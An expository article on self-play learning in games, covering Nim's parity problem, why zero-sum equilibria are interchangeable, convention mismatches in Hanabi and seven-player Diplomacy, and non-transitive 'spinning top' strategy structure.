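Each column of the exclusive-or calculation is a parity function, which reports whether a number of ones is odd or even. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the digits in a column. Their parity is

$$P(x) = (x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_n) \bmod 2$$

Changing any digit reverses the parity. If one digit is hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the others give no information about the parity. A network usually improves by finding partial patterns that make its guesses slightly better, but with parity its guesses don't improve until it takes every digit into account.

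Self-play adds wrong labels to this problem. Training marks each position with the result of the game, but a later mistake can hand the win to the other player. Suppose a game has eight more turns on which the player to move could force a win, and the player goes wrong on each with a probability of 10%. The label is correct only if the number of mistakes is even, which has a probability of

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.1)^8}{2} \approx 58\%$$

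Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing on parity problems of moderate length. A program that can't judge positions plays badly and so produces more wrong labels, which makes the problem worse.

They ran two further experiments to separate the effect of parity from that of self-play. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position. On five heaps, the tables' policy was right about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's. This is good evidence that the network was a major obstacle on the small board. But the tables were no better than the network at judging who was winning.

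In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. This result is weaker evidence about parity because the new game is also much easier in other ways. One player starts with 15 counters against the other's 10, so that player can make several mistakes and still win.

Zhou and Riis leave open the possibility that an AlphaZero-style program could master Nim, and suggest that a network designed to ignore the order of the heaps might learn more efficiently. They tested one main type of network and report a single training curve for each board size, so their results don't show how much the outcome varies between seeds.

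### What Nim implies for Go

Like KataGo's trouble with rings, the five-heap failure shows that a strong program can stay confidently wrong about a position even after a long search. Playing well from the normal starting position is therefore poor evidence that a program will play well from every other position.

Parity itself is a less convincing explanation for the errors in Go. Part of a Go board usually gives useful information about who is winning, which is why engines can improve gradually. Ladders come closest to Nim, because one distant stone can reverse the result, but the rest of the board still matters. Judging a ring requires counting its liberties or eyes, but whether the count is odd or even has no special importance. A network that sees most of a ring can estimate its liberties reasonably well.

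Go engines all overrate the safety of rings, but two Nim networks might choose different wrong moves if they are only guessing. Training several networks from different random seeds on the six-heap board would test this, since a computer can check all 46,080 positions. If two networks each misjudged 40% of the won positions independently, they would both be wrong on about 16% of them. A much larger overlap would suggest that they had learned the same wrong rule.

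## Hanabi and Diplomacy, where separate runs do not fit together

AlphaZero runs can differ in how they play the Ruy Lopez without putting either at a disadvantage when they play each other. In a game where the players must cooperate, a similar difference can ruin the result. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Diplomacy, a war game with two-player and seven-player versions, therefore help isolate the effect of the zero-sum objective.

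### Why equilibrium strategies are interchangeable

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected result when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$. The second player's expected result is $-u(x,y)$, so the second player wants $u$ to be as low as possible.

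Suppose two separate runs find the equilibria $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$. Then

$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y')$$

The first step holds because $x$ is a best reply to $y$, so switching to $x'$ can't help the first player. The second holds because $y'$ is a best reply to $x'$, so $y$ can't push $u$ any lower. Exchanging the names of the two equilibria gives

$$u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$$

Together, the two lines imply that all four results are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, $v$, which game theorists call the minimax value.

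If $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game whose value to the first player is $v$, then $(x,y')$ is also an equilibrium. No strategy scores more than $v$ against $y'$, and no strategy holds $x$ below $v$, because both come from equilibria with that value. If two runs had each learned chess perfectly, White from one run and Black from the other would get the same result as either run playing itself.

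### A game with two equally good conventions

Suppose two players each choose A or B without talking, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. The proof fails at its second step, which would require $u(B,A) \ge u(B,B)$, or $0 \ge 1$. That step relied on the second player wanting $u$ to be low, but here both players want it to be high.

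A run that trains on this game by self-play will settle on one of the two conventions and score 1 with itself. If each run settles on A or B with equal probability, two separate runs match half the time and average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.5$$

In a third equilibrium, both players toss a coin. This equilibrium scores 0.5, so the equilibria of a cooperative game can have different values.

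Researchers measure this problem by comparing how well an agent scores when paired with a copy of itself (self-play) and with agents from other runs (cross-play). A large gap means that the agent depends on conventions that agents from other runs don't share.

### How conventions arise in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's hand except their own. The team builds a stack in each of five colours, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Some shuffles make 25 impossible, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), and a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0.

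In Hanabi, a player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Because each hint uses up a turn, it helps to give hints extra meaning. A blue hint could also mean "discard your oldest card", if the partner knows the code. In self-play the same program gives and receives the hints, so any such code can develop. If a blue hint happens to precede a useful discard slightly more often than other hints do, the receiver learns to discard after it, which makes the hint more useful for requesting discards.

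The colours are interchangeable under the rules, so a code that uses blue for discards is no better than one that uses red. The five colours can swap names in $5! = 120$ ways, and each renaming turns a good strategy into an equally good one, often with a different code. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a mismatch between two agents from separate runs. One agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

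They trained twelve agents with each of four methods. All four build on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra task, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

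The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't reveal the problem. However, the drop from 23.97 to 2.52 can't be attributed to the seed alone, because each group of twelve combined four network designs with three seeds. Hu and colleagues also mention an earlier self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed. They had picked that agent for its cross-play, so 20.99 is probably higher than is typical, but it still suggests that differences between the network designs account for part of the failure.

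*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents from separate implementations cooperate worse than agents from separate seeds. The researchers varied details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, trained eight seeds of each version on the cooperative game Yokai, and kept the 11 of 22 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions, which is not a meaningful difference. But all of the agents were trained with Other-Play, a method designed to remove arbitrary choices, and ordinary self-play could be more sensitive to implementation details.

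### How Other-Play removes arbitrary conventions

Other-Play changes what each agent trains for. Instead of maximising the score with an exact copy of itself, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, this means shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. If one player gives a blue hint to request a discard, the other may see a red hint, so the code stops working and training drops it. Hints about the cards themselves survive, because they stay true under any relabelling.

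Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play always learns to pull one of the nine, but two separate runs agree only one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11. Other-Play treats the nine as interchangeable and chooses the tenth, which gives 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way. Other-Play would not help in the basic game of A and B, because that game has no third option.

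Other-Play must be given the symmetries in advance, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. One of the Hanabi agents trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this rule, but a partner from another run still won't have learned it. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs, while more complex ones differed in more ways. With three players, Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 when the players came from three separate runs, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021).

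Removing arbitrary codes also helped agents play with human partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Counting points scored before a third mistake, they averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 cases and worse in three. The difference is large, though the test included only 20 games with each agent.

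### Nearly perfect cross-play

Later work almost closed the gap without telling the program about the colours. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used a standard learning method that gives a policy a bonus for high entropy, which means spreading its probability over many actions. It made this bonus much larger than usual during training, then had each agent always play its most probable action afterwards.

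The choice between A and B shows why the size of the bonus matters. Let $p$ be the probability that each player chooses A. Choosing A is then worth $p$ and choosing B is worth $1-p$. Applying the condition that Forkel and colleagues derive for the point where training comes to rest gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2p-1}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\alpha = 0.25$ there are stable solutions near 2% and 98%, and a run will drift to one or the other. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the only solution is 50%, so every run ends in the same place. Unfortunately, that place is a coin toss, and the self-play score falls to the cross-play score instead of the other way round.

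The method works better when a game has a good option that needs no convention. In an example from the paper, two options score 2 if both players choose the same one and −2 if they choose different ones, while a third scores 1 if either player picks it. Ordinary runs learn one of the first two and average 0 when paired with each other. With a bonus somewhat above 1, they all learn the third option.

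Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate table entry for every situation. A correction withdrew an earlier claim that the proof also covered noisy training in finite steps, so the evidence for Hanabi is experimental. The table compares a low bonus of 0.01 with a high one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players). Both settings use the same kind of network and four or five seeds.

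| Players | Low bonus, self-play | Low bonus, cross-play | High bonus, self-play | High bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A second network design did slightly better, with 24.46 in two-player cross-play against 24.49 in self-play. The previous best cross-play score was 24.30.

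The low-bonus columns are better evidence about chance than SAD's 2.52, because the low-bonus runs differ only in their seed. The high-bonus columns show that the effect of chance depends on training as well as on the game. With the same rules and objective, changing one training setting turned runs that could hardly cooperate into almost perfect partners. In Yokai, however, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

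Learning from the same human culture doesn't guarantee a shared convention either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell the other which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each model described its choice as the usual or natural one in its written reasoning. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical model, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal in only about 5% of cases, down from 75%, and switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw. Newer models were not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus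 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Diplomacy with two players

In Diplomacy, players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can attack, hold its ground or support another unit, and a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders in a turn. In the "no-press" form, players can't negotiate.

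Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, without human games. Its training loop resembles AlphaZero's, but because Diplomacy players move simultaneously, DORA searches for an equilibrium among the actions its policy network proposes instead of searching a game tree.

DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. Its average score over 26 games was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, against top human players who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. So self-play from random weights was enough for superhuman play here, even with hidden simultaneous moves and an enormous number of possible actions.

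### Diplomacy with seven players

The full game has seven players and is still zero-sum, because they divide a fixed total score. But the theorem applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Suppose the choice between A and B also involved a third player, who makes no decisions and pays each of the others 1 whenever they match. The payoffs would then add up to zero, but the two conventions would be as incompatible as before.

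The same problem can arise in Diplomacy. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but one must order the attack and the other must support that exact attack. If they expect different attacks, both orders fail. Bakhtin and colleagues tested how well separately trained programs work together by placing one agent among six copies of another. Equal players would each score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot and HumanDNVI-NPU both started from human games, and HumanDNVI-NPU then improved through self-play.

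| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | HumanDNVI-NPU | 0.5% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A difference in strength could explain the results between HumanDNVI-NPU and SearchBot, because one scores far above 14.3% and the other far below. But it can't explain the results between DORA and SearchBot, where a lone copy of either program scores below 14.3% among copies of the other. The same pattern appears between the two DORA runs, which differ in their random seed: each plays well among its own copies and badly among the other's.

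Bakhtin and colleagues present this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria. That is plausible, but the scores show only that the strategies are incompatible. With more than two players, the training method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and there were only two runs of DORA. Either way, self-play alone didn't produce an agent that does well among human-like players. A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), therefore penalized agents during training for straying too far from human play.

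### Limits of the theorem for Go and chess

Trained Go and chess engines only approximate perfect play, and the theorem promises much less about approximations. Suppose two engines play each colour equally often, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their exploitabilities, on the scale where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. All the theory guarantees about a match between them is

$$-e_1 \le u(x_1,x_2) \le e_2$$

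since neither engine can do more damage than the other's worst opponent. If both numbers are zero, the match must be even. DORA shows how far from zero they can be. Bakhtin and colleagues trained exploiters against the two-player version, and the best won 90.5% of its games. This puts DORA's exploitability at 0.81 or more, assuming an even split of sides. Two engines with that much weakness could satisfy the inequality even if one won nine games in ten. When separately trained Go engines have close matches, as KataGo and ELF OpenGo did, that is a fact about the engines and their training, which the theorem alone doesn't guarantee.

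The theorem also determines only the value of a game, not which moves to play. A perfect strategy doesn't have to exploit mistakes. If chess is a draw with perfect play, a program that drew every game, even against beginners, would be playing an equilibrium strategy. A program's ability to beat weaker players must therefore come from something other than the need to play an equilibrium, such as the mistakes that occur during training.

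Self-play also gives a network little practice with positions it rarely reaches or moves it rarely tries. The Diplomacy paper describes an extreme case in which France is doing well unless Austria finds one of only two actions. Choosing actions at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. If the network never proposes either, it will keep rating the position as safe for France, much as Go networks rate surrounded rings as safe.

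DORA's training therefore looks for new actions by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in actions that already seem good. This raised its final rating in the two-player game from 927 to 1,023 Elo, which gives it an expected score of about 63% against the version without it. Trying random combinations of orders raised the rating only to 956. Also searching for extra actions during play reduced the best exploiter's win rate only from 90.5% to 85.8%. In two-player zero-sum games, an exact version of the algorithm, which uses a table instead of networks, provably reaches an equilibrium. The trained program beat top humans but was still far from an equilibrium.

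### Non-transitivity and the spinning top

A game is non-transitive if strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. No strategy in such a cycle is perfect, because each loses to another. Cycles also complicate self-play, since a program can keep beating its previous version without getting better overall.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies of most games people enjoy form a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for the variety of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone. It is widest in the middle and narrows again towards perfect play, where style matters less relative to skill.

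*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves that the middle can be very wide. In the proof, players use their early moves to tell each other their identification numbers, look up the pair in a prepared table, and then play to win or lose according to its entry. If the game lets them send $n$ bits while a win and a loss are both still possible, at least $2^n$ strategies (rounded down) can follow any table of results, including one long cycle. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, or 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

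Nobody would play like this, so the proof has little bearing on real engines, and it doesn't show that the top narrows. The evidence for narrowing comes from nine games. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues generated roughly 1,000 agents by varying the search method, its depth and the random seed. They found an equilibrium mixture of these agents, set aside every agent in it as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller at low and high strength.

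The Go agents played on a 3×3 board, and even there the strongest clusters contained more than one strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues expected this because the board is symmetrical. Strategies in a cluster may also simply draw with each other, as with a choice between two sound openings, so a cluster's size doesn't show whether it contains real cycles, in which each strategy beats one and loses to another.

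This account could explain why plain self-play works so well. In simulations with these agents, training cycled endlessly when the group of opponents was small, but nearly always reached the strongest strategy when the group was large enough. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search and a suitable network let an engine start high on the spinning top, where there are fewer styles of play to cover, so AlphaZero could improve without a large collection of different opponents.

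KataGo beats amateurs, who beat the weak adversaries that beat KataGo. This cycle is harder to fit into this picture. In a sample of just these three, the equilibrium would mix them in roughly equal parts, so a superhuman engine would share a cluster with an amateur. Czarnecki and colleagues generated their board-game agents with ordinary search. Some of the agents tried to lose, but none had trained to exploit a particular opponent, so the sample may make the upper part of the spinning top look narrower than it is. Repeating the clustering with an added exploiter trained against each of the strongest agents would show how large this effect is.
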